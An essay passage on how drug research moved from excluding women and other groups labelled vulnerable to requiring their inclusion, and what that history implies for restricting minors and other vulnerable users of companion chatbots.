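# Protecting vulnerable groups from AI without denying them its benefits

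## How medicine moved from keeping people out of research to requiring their inclusion

Protection by exclusion means keeping people out of a study, or away from a product, to spare them harm. They usually belong to what regulators call a vulnerable group, whose members seem more likely than others to suffer harm or exploitation, or less able to look after their own interests. Children, prisoners and pregnant women are the standard examples. From the 1960s to the early 1990s, American drug researchers treated nearly every woman who could become pregnant in much the same way. They then began including these women, largely because the people left out of the trials were taking the drugs anyway. Companies and lawmakers who now close some AI systems to certain groups face a similar choice.

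In 1981, researchers funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a study of aspirin and heart attacks. They enrolled some 22,000 physicians, all men, and found that those who took an aspirin every other day had fewer heart attacks. Testifying for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Nadel (1990), in *National Institutes of Health*, said that nobody knew whether the same habit would help women, harm them or do nothing. Women could buy aspirin the whole time. A similar gap in knowledge could arise for teenagers who use chatbots. In November 2025, Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, closed open-ended conversation to everyone under 18. A 15-year-old who then turns to another chatbot may be using a product that nobody has studied in people that age. The aspirin researchers left women out to save money,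 while Character.AI acted in the name of teenagers' safety.

### From the laboratory to the patient

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it in people. The human tests come in phases, which still follow the outline in a 1977 FDA description reprinted in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Lemke, 1979), a review for a Senate committee. In Phase I, some 20 to 80 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can learn how the body handles it and at what dose it becomes toxic. Phase II uses controlled trials to test whether the drug works, seldom giving it to more than 100 or 200 patients. Phase III trials are larger and measure benefits and side effects more precisely. Phase IV takes place after the drug is on sale and can include people the earlier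 phases missed.

If the results satisfy the FDA, it approves the drug with an official label that tells doctors what the drug treats, at what dose and with what risks. When the evidence covers only some kinds of patient, the label has to say so. Merton, in *Impact of Current Federal Regulations on the Inclusion of Female Subjects*, thought the FDA could have applied this rule to drugs that companies had tested only in men. But doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for people or purposes that its approval does not cover, which is called off-label use. They then have to extrapolate, applying the study's results to people who were not in it. Prescribing to women usually wasn't even off-label, because an approval for adults covered them whether or not the trials had included them. So keeping a group out of the trials does little to keep it away from the drug, and mostly means that nobody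 has worked out the dose for that group.

An institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study before it can start. The board has at least five members with varied backgrounds, at least one of them from outside the institution running the study. They weigh the risks against the likely benefits, check what the researchers will tell participants before they consent, and ask whether the selection of participants is fair. A cautious board can also insist that researchers exclude a group.

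### Poisonings and the laws that followed them

In September 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used safely as a tablet or powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. The FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" on the bottle implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

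Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people by the FDA's count, many of them children whose doctors were treating them for sore throats. (*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, a journal history of the episode, puts the number at 105.) The victims were harmed as patients, by a product on which no one had done any research. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

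Thalidomide repeated the pattern on a far larger scale. It went on sale in 1958 as a sedative and a remedy for nausea in early pregnancy, and 20 countries allowed it to be sold over the counter. The FDA's own history credits Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, with keeping the drug off the American market. According to the Institute of Medicine's 1994 report *Women and Health Research*, thalidomide had affected about 8,000 children by 1962, most visibly with severe limb malformations. Congress responded that year with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and required the FDA to collect reports of adverse reactions.

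Drug companies grew wary of letting any premenopausal woman into a trial, though the amendments did not call for this. Johnson and Fee (1994), in *Women's Participation in Clinical Research*, pointed out that this caution fit the facts poorly, since the makers of thalidomide were liable because they had tested the drug too little and had ignored results that pointed to reproductive harm. Testing it only on men would presumably not have shielded them from claims over a drug they marketed to women.

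Johnson and Fee's reasoning about liability also applies to prevention. Most of the mothers took thalidomide as an ordinary medicine, so restricting trials to men would not have protected them. Some women in the United States did receive it through what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated clinical trial of about 20,000 patients. But this was research mainly in name, since the manufacturer gave the drug to "investigating" doctors, who gave it to their patients. Proper animal studies of reproduction, or attention to the first bad reports, might have stopped the drug early. A trial that included pregnant women would have caught the damage only if researchers had followed the pregnancies to birth, and it would have harmed some children, though probably far fewer than 8,000.

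Lawsuits over a second drug, diethylstilbestrol (DES), made companies more determined to keep fertile women out of research. Doctors in the 1940s and 1950s prescribed this synthetic hormone to prevent miscarriage, and continued to do so after large controlled trials had found that it did not work. Around 1970, some of these women's daughters began to develop a rare vaginal cancer. The resulting lawsuits were expensive, but as the Institute of Medicine observes, the claims again arose from medical practice and not from formal research.

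### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

The drug disasters resulted from failures to test. Over the same years, a series of scandals revealed that researchers were also using people who had not agreed to take part and could hardly refuse. In 1963 it came out that a physician at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn was injecting live cancer cells into frail elderly patients without proper consent. Three years later Henry Beecher, a Harvard anesthesiologist, published 22 examples of abuse in respectable medical research. The worst case, the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, became public in the early 1970s. Starting in 1932, government-funded researchers had observed about 400 African American men with syphilis and left many of them untreated long after antibiotics became widely available. There is no evidence that the men gave informed consent.

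Until the Tuskegee study was exposed, the main safeguard in research had been the researcher's good character, according to Emanuel and Grady's *Four Paradigms of Clinical Research and Research Oversight*. Few people would accept that afterward. In May 1974, federal regulations made the review board a formal institution, and in July Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up a national commission to work out the ethics of research on human beings. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those whose capacity to decide is reduced. Beneficence means maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice means choosing participants fairly.

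Later readers have found support in Belmont for both protection and access. The first principle already contains a tension, since it tells researchers to defer to people's choices and also to shield some people from them. The second contains another: Johnson and Fee quote a passage in which the commission asked researchers to be concerned about the loss of benefits that research might bring, as well as about the risk to participants. In the 1970s, however, regulators leaned heavily toward protection. They prohibited most research with prisoners and limited research with pregnant women, and the rules came to list both, along with children, as groups in need of extra safeguards. (What such a list gets wrong is a question of its own.)

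Feminists did not at first object to women's exclusion from research or ask for them to be included. The early women's health organizations, such as the Boston women's collective behind the manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, were concerned about DES, including reports that researchers had given it to women without telling them. Johnson and Fee describe their complaint as one about inappropriate inclusion. They wanted better consent procedures and more protection. For most of the 1970s, officials, companies and activists all favored caution about including women in research, though for different reasons.

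### The guideline of 1977

The FDA put this consensus into writing in September 1977, in general guidelines for testing drugs. The guidelines defined a "woman of childbearing potential" as a premenopausal female capable of becoming pregnant, expressly including women who used contraception, were single or had husbands with vasectomies. In general, these women were to stay out of the earliest studies, which establish the dose. They could join later studies once Phase II had produced adequate evidence that the drug worked and was relatively safe, and once certain animal studies were complete. Animal studies on fertility and early gestation, on birth defects, and on late pregnancy, delivery and nursing all had to be finished before large trials with fertile women began.

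The rule had exceptions. A woman could receive an experimental drug without the animal studies if it might save or prolong her life. Women who had been in an institution long enough to establish that they were not pregnant could also take part, and the FDA remarked that women in prison might count as unable to conceive while there. It was strange to relax the rule for women in institutions, because researchers had mistreated institutionalized people over the previous decades.

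The FDA advised a blanket exclusion of women when there was no evidence either way about harm, but for men it wanted a judgment about the particular drug even when there was evidence of harm. If a drug had damaged the testicles or sperm of laboratory animals, men could still enter a trial, depending on the nature of the damage, the dose, the disease, the importance of the drug and the length of treatment.

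The rule concerned only early trials, and the guidelines were not mandatory, according to their foreword. But Merton found that research plans routinely excluded "pregnant and lactating women and women of childbearing potential." Her explanation is that no prudent lawyer would tell a client to ignore an FDA guideline, because a court might treat it as the standard of care. Pauker (2002), in *From Protectionism to Access*, a Harvard Law School student paper, reports that investigators and review boards tended to extend the exclusion to every phase. They worried about unborn children and about being sued, but they also found men easier and cheaper to recruit, and thought that hormonal cycles would make the results harder to interpret. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, maintained that the guideline did not require anyone to exclude women, but by Merton's account few researchers had heard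 this.

Merton also noticed that companies did not have to carry out the animal studies that fertile women were supposed to wait for, which is probably the most damaging point against the guideline. A company could run the studies alongside the human trials, or never, and still sell the drug, provided the label stated that its effects on reproduction were unknown. The guideline could therefore keep a woman out of a monitored trial with pregnancy tests but leave her free to take the same drug at home while pregnant, with no data on its reproductive effects.

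### AIDS activists and the GAO

The first serious attack on the consensus came in the mid-1980s from people dying of AIDS. There was no effective treatment, and patients with a year or two to live objected to the rules that controlled access to experimental drugs. As Emanuel and Grady describe it, activists argued that taking part in research could be a benefit and that denying it did harm. For someone certain to die without treatment, they argued, a rule against trying anything was more dangerous than an unknown drug, and the patient, not an official, was the right judge of that risk. In May 1987 the FDA gave way and issued regulations that widened access to experimental drugs for serious and life-threatening illnesses.

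The AIDS activists' argument is very strong when the alternative is death and much weaker for a new cold remedy, a contrast the activists drew themselves. Emanuel and Grady add that it is weak for studies on healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from taking part. Phase I trials usually rely on healthy volunteers, so the argument could not by itself justify overturning the 1977 rule, which already made an exception for life-saving drugs.

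Women's health advocates borrowed the activists' tactics and added the argument their case had lacked, which was about evidence. In 1985 a task force of the U.S. Public Health Service concluded that the neglect of women's concerns in research had compromised both the health information available to women and the care they received. This mattered to any woman who would one day take a drug being tested, even if she was not dying and did not want a place in a trial. Together, the two lines of thought form what may be called the access argument, which holds that exclusion wrongs a group by withholding benefits from it and by leaving it without evidence about what it will use anyway.

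The idea of justice also changed. After Tuskegee, fair selection had mainly meant that researchers should not put the risks of research on people too poor or powerless to refuse. Critics now argued that fairness also required a share of the benefits, including the treatment a trial offers and the knowledge it produces. In Emanuel and Grady's account, people began to see exclusion as harmful and unjust, where they had once seen it as the remedy for exploitation. The older concern remained, so a research program can be unfair by exposing vulnerable people to too much of the risk or by denying them the benefits.

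The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, responded to the task force in 1986 with a policy that urged applicants to include women or explain why not, but little changed. Nadel told a House subcommittee on June 18, 1990, that NIH had taken almost three years to issue detailed instructions to its staff, and that the booklet most applicants used still did not mention the policy. GAO's auditors had read about 50 recent grant applications. About 20 percent did not state the sex of the people to be studied, and over a third promised to include both sexes without saying in what proportions. Reviewers had approved one all-male study related to coronary artery disease, reasoning that the disease affects men disproportionately, though it is also a serious health problem in women.

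The hearing caused an uproar that went somewhat beyond the findings. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the next day that women were "still largely excluded" from NIH-funded research. Nadel had testified that NIH kept no accessible data showing how many women its studies enrolled. A few years later, the Institute of Medicine's committee reviewed the published surveys and judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether women had participated less than men in clinical studies overall. In 1992, a second GAO inquiry examined drugs that the FDA had recently approved. Most of the studies included women, but for more than 60 percent of the drugs, women made up a smaller share of the test population than of the patients with the disease, and companies often failed to analyze the results by sex. The FDA and the industry disputed GAO's standard for what counts as representative.

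The FDA had advised keeping fertile women out of early trials, and researchers complied and often went further. Several of the most influential heart studies, including the aspirin study and another with 12,866 men, enrolled no women, although heart disease was the leading cause of death in women too. Protection does not explain all of these exclusions. Officials cited cost in the aspirin study, and defenders of the heart trials pointed to what looked at the time like an epidemic among middle-aged men. Lifting a protective rule would not fix exclusions that had other causes, which is one reason reformers wanted to require women's inclusion as well as repeal the rule.

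### The two reforms of 1993

Representatives Patricia Schroeder and Olympia Snowe introduced a package of women's health bills in July 1990, and parts of it went into a larger bill on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). President Bush vetoed that bill in June 1992 over an unrelated provision on fetal tissue. President Clinton signed its successor, the NIH Revitalization Act, on June 10, 1993, which required NIH-funded clinical research to include women and minorities. Six weeks later, the Food and Drug Administration lifted its 1977 restriction on including women who could become pregnant in early drug trials.

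The Act is an inclusion mandate, a rule that requires researchers or makers to enroll a group or to study a product in it. Under its text, which the Institute of Medicine reprinted, the Director of NIH must ensure that women take part in each clinical research project that NIH conducts or supports, and that members of minority groups take part in such research. The Director must also ensure that clinical trials allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects women or minorities differently from other participants. This requires subgroup analysis, meaning separate results for a group in addition to the overall result. Subgroup analysis is by far the more expensive of the two requirements, because a trial large enough to show that a drug works may be much too small to show that it works differently in one group.

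The NIH Director can waive inclusion where it would be inappropriate given the participants' health or the purpose of the research, or in other circumstances the Director designates. Researchers also need not include a group in a clinical trial if substantial scientific data already show no significant difference in effect. Cost, the reason officials had given for exclusion in the aspirin study, cannot justify excluding a group from a clinical trial. In other clinical research, it can do so only if data of comparable quality are being obtained elsewhere. From fiscal year 1995, the Director could not approve a proposal for funding unless it specified how it would comply with the law.

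The Act's requirements apply only to research that NIH supports, which is how the guidelines implementing the Act define clinical research (NIH, 1994). They do not cover trials that drug companies pay for themselves, yet regulators rely mostly on those trials to decide whether a new drug reaches the market and what its label contains.

The FDA regulates those trials, and it published its new guideline on July 22, 1993. In the *Guideline for the Study and Evaluation of Gender Differences*, the agency acknowledged concerns that its 1977 rule had been too rigid and had taken the decision to participate away from women. It dropped the restriction on women in early trials. In its announcement, the FDA (1993) explained that review boards, investigators and patients should have a greater role in deciding whether women take part and how to avoid exposing a fetus to the drug. Under the guideline,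 companies should include both sexes, analyze their data for sex differences and, where feasible, study how the menstrual cycle and hormonal contraceptives interact with the drug. Researchers should test women for pregnancy, counsel them on contraception and tell participants when animal reproduction studies are incomplete.

The 1993 guideline uses "should" throughout. The FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025) explains that such guidance is not legally enforceable except where it cites a statute or regulation. The 1977 guideline had the same status, yet researchers followed it and went beyond its recommendations. Fear of lawsuits and the convenience of recruiting men gave companies their own reasons to follow advice to exclude women, but no comparable pressure pushed them to follow advice to include them, a difference the 1993 drafters may have underrated.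 The FDA's *Regulations, Guidance, and Reports related to Women's Health* lists the firmer rules the agency added later. Since 1998, companies applying for approval have had to present their results by sex, age and race. Since 2000, the FDA has been able to halt a trial for a life-threatening disease if it excludes women or men because they could have children.

The 1993 Act requires inclusion in government-funded research, while the FDA's guideline of the same year mainly withdrew the agency's own advice to exclude and otherwise relied on persuasion. Pregnant women gained little from either. The FDA's precautions are still meant to keep them out of early trials, and the federal regulations on human research continued to list them as a vulnerable group, along with children and prisoners.

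## What it means to call a group vulnerable

Until 2018, the federal list of vulnerable groups included pregnant women among people who might be "vulnerable to coercion or undue influence." That description fits prisoners, who may fear punishment if they refuse to join a study or hope for early release if they agree. It fits pregnant women poorly, because pregnancy does not put a woman in a researcher's power or make a consent form harder to understand. The regulators were presumably worried about the fetus, and "vulnerable" was vague enough to cover that concern too.

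### Four problems under one word

Schroeder and Gefenas (2009), in *Vulnerability*, define people as vulnerable when a particular harm is reasonably likely to befall them and they largely lack the ability or the means to protect themselves. The dictionary requires only exposure to possible harm, which describes everybody. A widely used international guideline requires only a serious inability to protect one's own interests, which leaves out the danger. Malaria shows why a definition needs both parts. Nobody who stays in Cologne is vulnerable to malaria, however poor or ill-informed they are, and a traveler who can afford preventive drugs faces the danger but has a defense against it. Young children lack the ability to protect themselves, while a destitute adult who cannot read may lack only the means, and could gain them through schooling or a free clinic.

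On this definition, calling someone vulnerable makes little sense without naming the harm. Regulators and ethicists often leave the harm out, and they conflate at least four problems that need different remedies.

A drug trial is more likely to harm a man with failing kidneys than other participants, because the drug may build up in his blood. If he already understands this risk, a clearer consent form will not help him, but a lower dose and frequent blood tests might. By contrast, a study that collects one saliva sample from a four-year-old girl is almost harmless, but she cannot give meaningful consent, so a parent has to decide for her.

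An uninsured adult may understand a risky study and join anyway, because it is the only way to see a doctor. That person is at risk of exploitation, or being taken unfair advantage of. *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) takes up the philosopher Robert Goodin's observation that exploitation becomes easy when one side controls something the other needs and cannot get elsewhere. The remedy is to provide medical care outside the study, or fairer terms within it. A pregnant woman with severe asthma may be fully able to decide for herself, with nobody trying to exploit her, and still get poor treatment because no one has worked out the right dose. The remedy in her case is research to establish that dose.

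Keeping people out of a study guards against the study's risks, invalid consent and exploitation, but it tends to prolong poor treatment like hers.

### The American list and the Declaration of Helsinki

The American rules are in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The first portion, known as the Common Rule and shared by many federal agencies, directs review boards to be especially alert when a study involves certain categories of people, and gives examples. Further subparts add detailed conditions for pregnant women and fetuses (Subpart B), prisoners (Subpart C) and children (Subpart D). The Belmont Report had taken a similar approach, naming racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions. Belonging to a listed group does not formally bar anyone from research.

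Pregnant women were probably listed under "coercion" in the old Common Rule because its drafters reused a general list of groups that needed extra care for various reasons, though the heading fitted only some of them. Eliza Hurley, a director at the research-ethics association PRIM&R (2017), noted that the rule mentioned vulnerable people in three places but specified a kind of vulnerability, to coercion or undue influence, only in the third. Subpart B supports this reading, since it deals mostly with the fetus. *Brief Overview of the Revised Common Rule and Subpart B* (Buchanan, 2017) explains that researchers must, where appropriate, have data from pregnant animals and from women who are not pregnant. If a study offers no prospect of direct benefit to the woman or the fetus, the risk to the fetus must be no more than minimal. If only the fetus stands to benefit, the father usually has to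 consent as well.

The revised rule took effect in July 2018. *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (Department of Health and Human Services, 2018) lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people as vulnerable. It no longer lists pregnant women or the "handicapped", a change that most public comments had supported. But Buchanan, who worked in the office that oversees these rules, pointed out that Subpart B, which sets the conditions for research on pregnant women, applied exactly as before.

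Hurley thought the correction was long overdue. She blamed the label for keeping pregnant women out of the vast majority of trials, and argued that if they were vulnerable to anything, it was the inadequate treatment that followed. She was less happy that all three passages now refer only to coercion and undue influence. Officials had suggested while drafting the rule that boards need not consider any other vulnerability. This leaves out people whose other illnesses make a study unusually dangerous for them, people whom researchers single out to bear the burdens, and people excluded merely because they are inconvenient to recruit. An adviser at the federal oversight office observed that a board can still consider all of these groups when it asks whether the selection of participants is fair, but Hurley feared that boards would take the narrower wording as permission to ignore them.

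The Declaration of Helsinki is the international statement of research ethics for physicians. The version that Schroeder and Gefenas criticized listed populations needing special protection, including the medically disadvantaged, people who would not benefit personally from the research, and people whose care was combined with research. That list covers nearly everyone who joins a study. The World Medical Association adopted a new version in October 2024. Paragraph 19 now describes people as being "in a situation of more vulnerability" because of factors that may be fixed or may change with the context. It warns that excluding people with distinctive health needs can prolong or worsen the disparities they suffer, and it asks researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion.

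PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, persuaded the drafters to refer to people "being wronged" as well as harmed, because deceiving participants wrongs them even if it does not harm them. The project also asked for a phrase about including people "fairly and responsibly." In this text, vulnerability is a reason to plan for someone's participation, whereas the older approach made it easy to use the word as a reason to exclude them.

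### Labels, layers and the harm that protection can do

The best-known criticism of lists of vulnerable groups is a 2004 paper by Carol Levine and colleagues, *The limitations of "vulnerability" as a protection for human research participants*. They argued that the concept is too broad, because it stereotypes whole categories of people and can stretch to include almost anyone, and too narrow, because it directs attention to the participants and away from the study. A competent adult is in danger if the research plan is unsafe, the researcher has a financial stake in the result or the institution is badly run, and no list of groups will reveal this. *Vulnerability to Influence*, a reply to the paper, largely agreed and compared the label to vagrancy laws, which punished people for their status.

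The two complaints correspond to two kinds of error. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes Levine's argument in these terms. A list produces false positives, who face restrictions they do not need, and false negatives, who need protection but fit no category. Schroeder and Gefenas borrow an example of a false positive from the ethicist David Resnik. If a board counts everyone in the developing world as vulnerable, it must give a prosperous businessman in South Africa the same protections as a poor villager in Ethiopia. Extending the list to cover the false negatives creates more false positives. According to a compilation that Schroeder and Gefenas cite, international guidelines had named more than 20 vulnerable groups by 2008, including both the very sick and healthy volunteers.

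Two imagined studies show how much a group's vulnerability depends on the research itself. In one, healthy British volunteers take an experimental HIV vaccine in a Phase I trial. In the other, Kenyan sex workers let researchers use their stored blood samples to search for a vaccine. Schroeder and Gefenas check both groups for four signs of likely harm: a poor balance of risk and benefit, a breach of privacy, invalid consent, and lack of access to what the research produces. The British volunteers accept a risk with no medical benefit and may not understand it. The Kenyan women may wrongly expect the research to improve their health, and would probably be too poor to get the finished vaccine. Each group has two of the four signs. If the groups swap studies, the Kenyan women have three and the British volunteers have one.

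The count is crude because it gives a dangerous injection the same weight as a misunderstood form. Still, it shows that a group label is a poor guide to a person's risk until one knows what the researchers plan to do. It also shows that labels have some use, since the Kenyan women's lack of access to a future vaccine applies in both studies.

The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that ethicists think of vulnerability as layers instead of a label. *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* recounts that she objected to treating women as vulnerable by nature when particular conditions make them so. A layer is one source of risk in one setting. People can gain or lose layers, and several may overlap. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains that a layer can lie dormant until an event triggers it, and that some layers trigger others.

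*Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* applies the approach to psychiatric inpatients, whom researchers have excluded from genetic studies in low- and middle-income countries. A board using a list might ask nothing more once it saw that the participants were on a psychiatric ward. A board looking for layers would ask whether each patient can currently understand the study, and whether patients feel unable to refuse the doctors who control their discharge. Treatment may restore a patient's understanding. If patients feel pressured, someone from outside the hospital can ask for consent. Both measures protect patients without excluding them from the research.

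Rogers and colleagues sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people, and it varies with age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. Their example is a family that a flood has driven from its home. With insurance and a government that helps, the family may recover within weeks, but in a poor country the loss can be permanent. Pathogenic vulnerability, in the sense that matters most here, is vulnerability that a measure creates or worsens although it was meant to reduce it. (Rogers and colleagues also use the term for the effects of abusive relationships and political oppression.)

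Rogers and colleagues' main example of pathogenic vulnerability is from Australia. In 2007 an official inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children in the Northern Territory found several causes, including a history of dispossession and the distance between remote communities and the nearest police and counseling services. The federal government then launched an emergency intervention in the name of protecting the children. Rogers and colleagues argue that the intervention treated people at risk of harm as though they were also less competent, and so left them with new vulnerabilities. Regulators had made a similar mistake when they treated a risk to the fetus as a problem with the woman's ability to consent. The pregnant woman with asthma is also an example of pathogenic vulnerability if nobody knows her dose because earlier researchers kept women like her out of trials to protect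 them.

### Vulnerable situations in conversations with chatbots

Xu and colleagues apply these ideas to chatbots that remember their users, address them warmly and seem to care about them. They start from the premise that the same sympathetic sentence may comfort one person and strengthen another's delusion. They argue that a chatbot should respond to a "vulnerability situation", which combines the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the kind of relationship that is developing and the design of the product, including whether it has a long memory and whether the company has a commercial reason to keep people talking. They reject making every chatbot colder, because some isolated people benefit from the warmth. They also reject separate restrictions that apply to people only because they belong to a listed group, such as minors or older adults. The table summarizes the five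 situations they distinguish.

| Situation | What is at stake | How a sympathetic reply can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily safety, in an emergency or a long illness | It soothes someone who should be getting help |
| Emotional | The ability to manage strong feelings | It deepens distress or feeds a need for constant reassurance |
| Cognitive | The soundness of the user's beliefs | It goes along with a false belief and so seems to confirm it |
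| Autonomy | The user's control over decisions | It steers the user unnoticed, or gradually takes decisions over |
| Relational | The user's ties with other people | It becomes the user's main relationship and displaces others |

Group membership still has a role in this scheme. Xu and colleagues reject what may be called a group gate, in which membership alone decides whether a person gets access. They accept what may be called a group prior, in which membership is a reason for more care at the start, and evidence about the person or situation can change how much care is needed. A gate would keep every 80-year-old away from companion chatbots, which are designed or used for an ongoing emotional relationship. With a prior, the chatbot might begin more cautiously with an 80-year-old and become less cautious if nothing in the conversations gave cause for concern.

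They illustrate the trouble with gates using the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has congestive heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for older adults, the chronically ill and the isolated might all apply, and they might conflict. A company could follow the strictest rule, but then every additional misfortune brings another restriction. Or it could follow whichever rule its software matches first, which makes the protection arbitrary. If the strictest rule barred older adults from companion chatbots, this user would lose a source of companionship while grieving, even if the chatbot had done no harm.

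Xu and colleagues take the case no further, but their requirements for the five situations suggest how a chatbot should behave. Heart failure is usually a long-term burden rather than an emergency, so the chatbot should help with a question about low-salt cooking without steering the conversation to a crisis line. When the user talks about the spouse, it should acknowledge the loss before giving advice, and avoid endless reassurance. Because the user lives alone, it should not use endearments or suggest that it understands them as nobody else does, and it should occasionally encourage them to call a friend or relative. If the user wants it to agree that the heart medication is useless, it should say plainly what it does and does not know, lay out the options and suggest asking the doctor. The user's age alone changes little, because Xu and colleagues associate older adults with the cognitive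 situation mainly when their cognition is declining.

Now suppose the user writes that they cannot catch their breath, and that it must be the grief. A reply that only consoles them could be fatal, since breathlessness is also a sign of worsening heart failure. The chatbot should stop discussing the spouse, say that this may be an emergency and tell the user how to get help. The most urgent of the user's situations determines what the chatbot does first, so nobody has to decide whether the user is mainly old, ill or bereaved.

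The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. The chatbot may detect the danger only if it has a record of the heart failure from an earlier conversation, and it can detect a growing dependence only by comparing conversations over weeks or months. Yet Xu and colleagues want its assessments to expire, and they forbid any lasting classification of users. A record that someone is widowed, has heart failure and talks to the chatbot every night is already close to such a classification, even if it stores only facts and no verdict on the person. Xu and colleagues also concede that current systems cannot reliably meet their requirements, and their paper does not test a working system.

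### What lists still do better

A list is much easier to run. A company can check a user's age once, at sign-up, and a regulator can find out whether it did. Judging situations means interpreting millions of conversations, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was doing it well. Mistakes are also easier to notice with a list. A 17-year-old who cannot get in knows why and can complain, but a user may never find out that a chatbot has classified them as too attached and become less warm in response. Xu and colleagues want users to be able to dispute such assessments, which is possible only if the company tells users about them. Lists also have practical weaknesses, since people lie about their age and age checks make errors.

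Simple categories can also help a busy reviewer notice problems they would otherwise overlook. Some ethicists consider vulnerability a redundant idea because the concerns behind it are really about harm or consent. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* replies that the idea is useful if people would otherwise miss those concerns. A list of vulnerable groups can serve as a reminder without determining who may take part.

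The objection about privacy is more serious. An age limit requires one fact about a person, while a system that looks for grief, dependence or delusion has to analyze the most intimate things people write. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma. A journalist who wanted stricter rules for parents who make money from videos of their children asked one of the researchers to measure how often children appeared in such videos. This would have meant running face recognition and emotion detection on the children the journalist hoped to protect from exposure. A chatbot differs in that it has to process every message anyway to reply. The added intrusion comes from searching the messages for signs of weakness and keeping the results, which a company could also use to keep lonely customers.

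Even critics of lists of vulnerable groups make an exception for children. Levine, interviewed in *Group questions value of vulnerability designation*, said that she and her colleagues respected the need to protect children and wanted boards to consider individual vulnerability as well. With minors, Xu and colleagues worry most that thousands of ordinary, pleasant conversations may teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question it. No single conversation would look wrong, so a system that watches for warning signs would find none. They accept that age is the only available guide to this risk.

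They still describe age as a prior and not a gate, but for this risk the difference is small. A prior should change with evidence about the person, and if the harm leaves no trace in what a 14-year-old writes, nothing they write can show that the extra caution is unnecessary. The caution then has to cover all minors until studies of minors show whether the harm is real. This is a good argument for fixed rules about how chatbots talk to minors, such as a ban on declarations of love, but a weaker one for barring minors from chatbots altogether. The worry is about simulated relationships, and a chatbot can explain algebra to a 14-year-old without pretending to be a friend.

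## The arguments for keeping vulnerable groups out and for letting them in

The usual case for barring minors, or any other group, altogether is the protectionist argument, which holds that a group's higher risk, or its weaker ability to protect itself, justifies keeping it out. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The group faces more harm than other people do.
2. Its members cannot protect themselves through consent or caution.
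3. Whoever offers the product gains from exposing them to it.
4. The harm may be irreversible.
5. Exclusion costs the group little, or someone can undo it later.

Each premise rules out a gentler policy. If people cannot protect themselves and the seller profits from exposing them, it is no use leaving the decision to either. If the harm is irreversible, regulators cannot let people in, wait for injuries and then change the rules. And if people lose little by being excluded, wrongly keeping them out is a smaller mistake than wrongly letting them in.

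### Testing the case for exclusion

Some groups do face more danger, as patients with failing kidneys do in many drug trials, and cancer trials set limits on age and health partly for this reason. An interviewee in HemOnc Today's *Strict cancer trial eligibility criteria ensure patient safety* called patient safety the primary goal. But a greater risk of side effects does not mean that someone does worse with a drug than without it. A person with advanced lung cancer and weak kidneys may face a higher risk from treatment than other patients do and still be worse off without it. The relevant comparison is between how the same person would fare with and without the product, rather than between the group and healthier people.

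Small children cannot give meaningful consent, and caution cannot protect anyone from a danger that nobody has discovered. Researchers have also mistreated vulnerable people, as in the Willowbrook study, where they infected otherwise healthy children with hepatitis. *The Implicit and Explicit Exclusion of People with Disabilities in Clinical Trials* (2024), a report by the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, cites the study as an example of the mistreatment behind disabled Americans' distrust of medicine. But people are often unable to consent because of the way researchers ask. A blind man cannot read a printed consent form, but he can understand one read aloud to him. A woman with a mild intellectual disability may need only more time and a caregiver beside her. The council recommends that consent documents offer this kind of help.

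The worry about profit comes from long experience with quack cures. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered whether terminally ill patients could have laetrile, a supposed cancer drug that the FDA had not approved. The federal appeals judge Griffith (2007) recounted in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* that the Court pointed to a history of "resourceful entrepreneurs" and concluded that Congress could reasonably protect dying patients, like everyone else, from them. A company that earns more the longer a lonely person talks to its chatbot invites the same suspicion.

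Still, almost every seller gains from almost every customer, so profit alone does not show that one group needs special rules. Regulators can also reduce the profit motive without excluding patients. The FDA lets companies supply some experimental drugs to seriously ill people outside trials, but only at cost. The patients in Griffith's case complained that this ban on profit kept many companies from taking part. Excluding people can also save money, since a trial of healthy, well-insured people who speak the researchers' language is probably cheaper to run.

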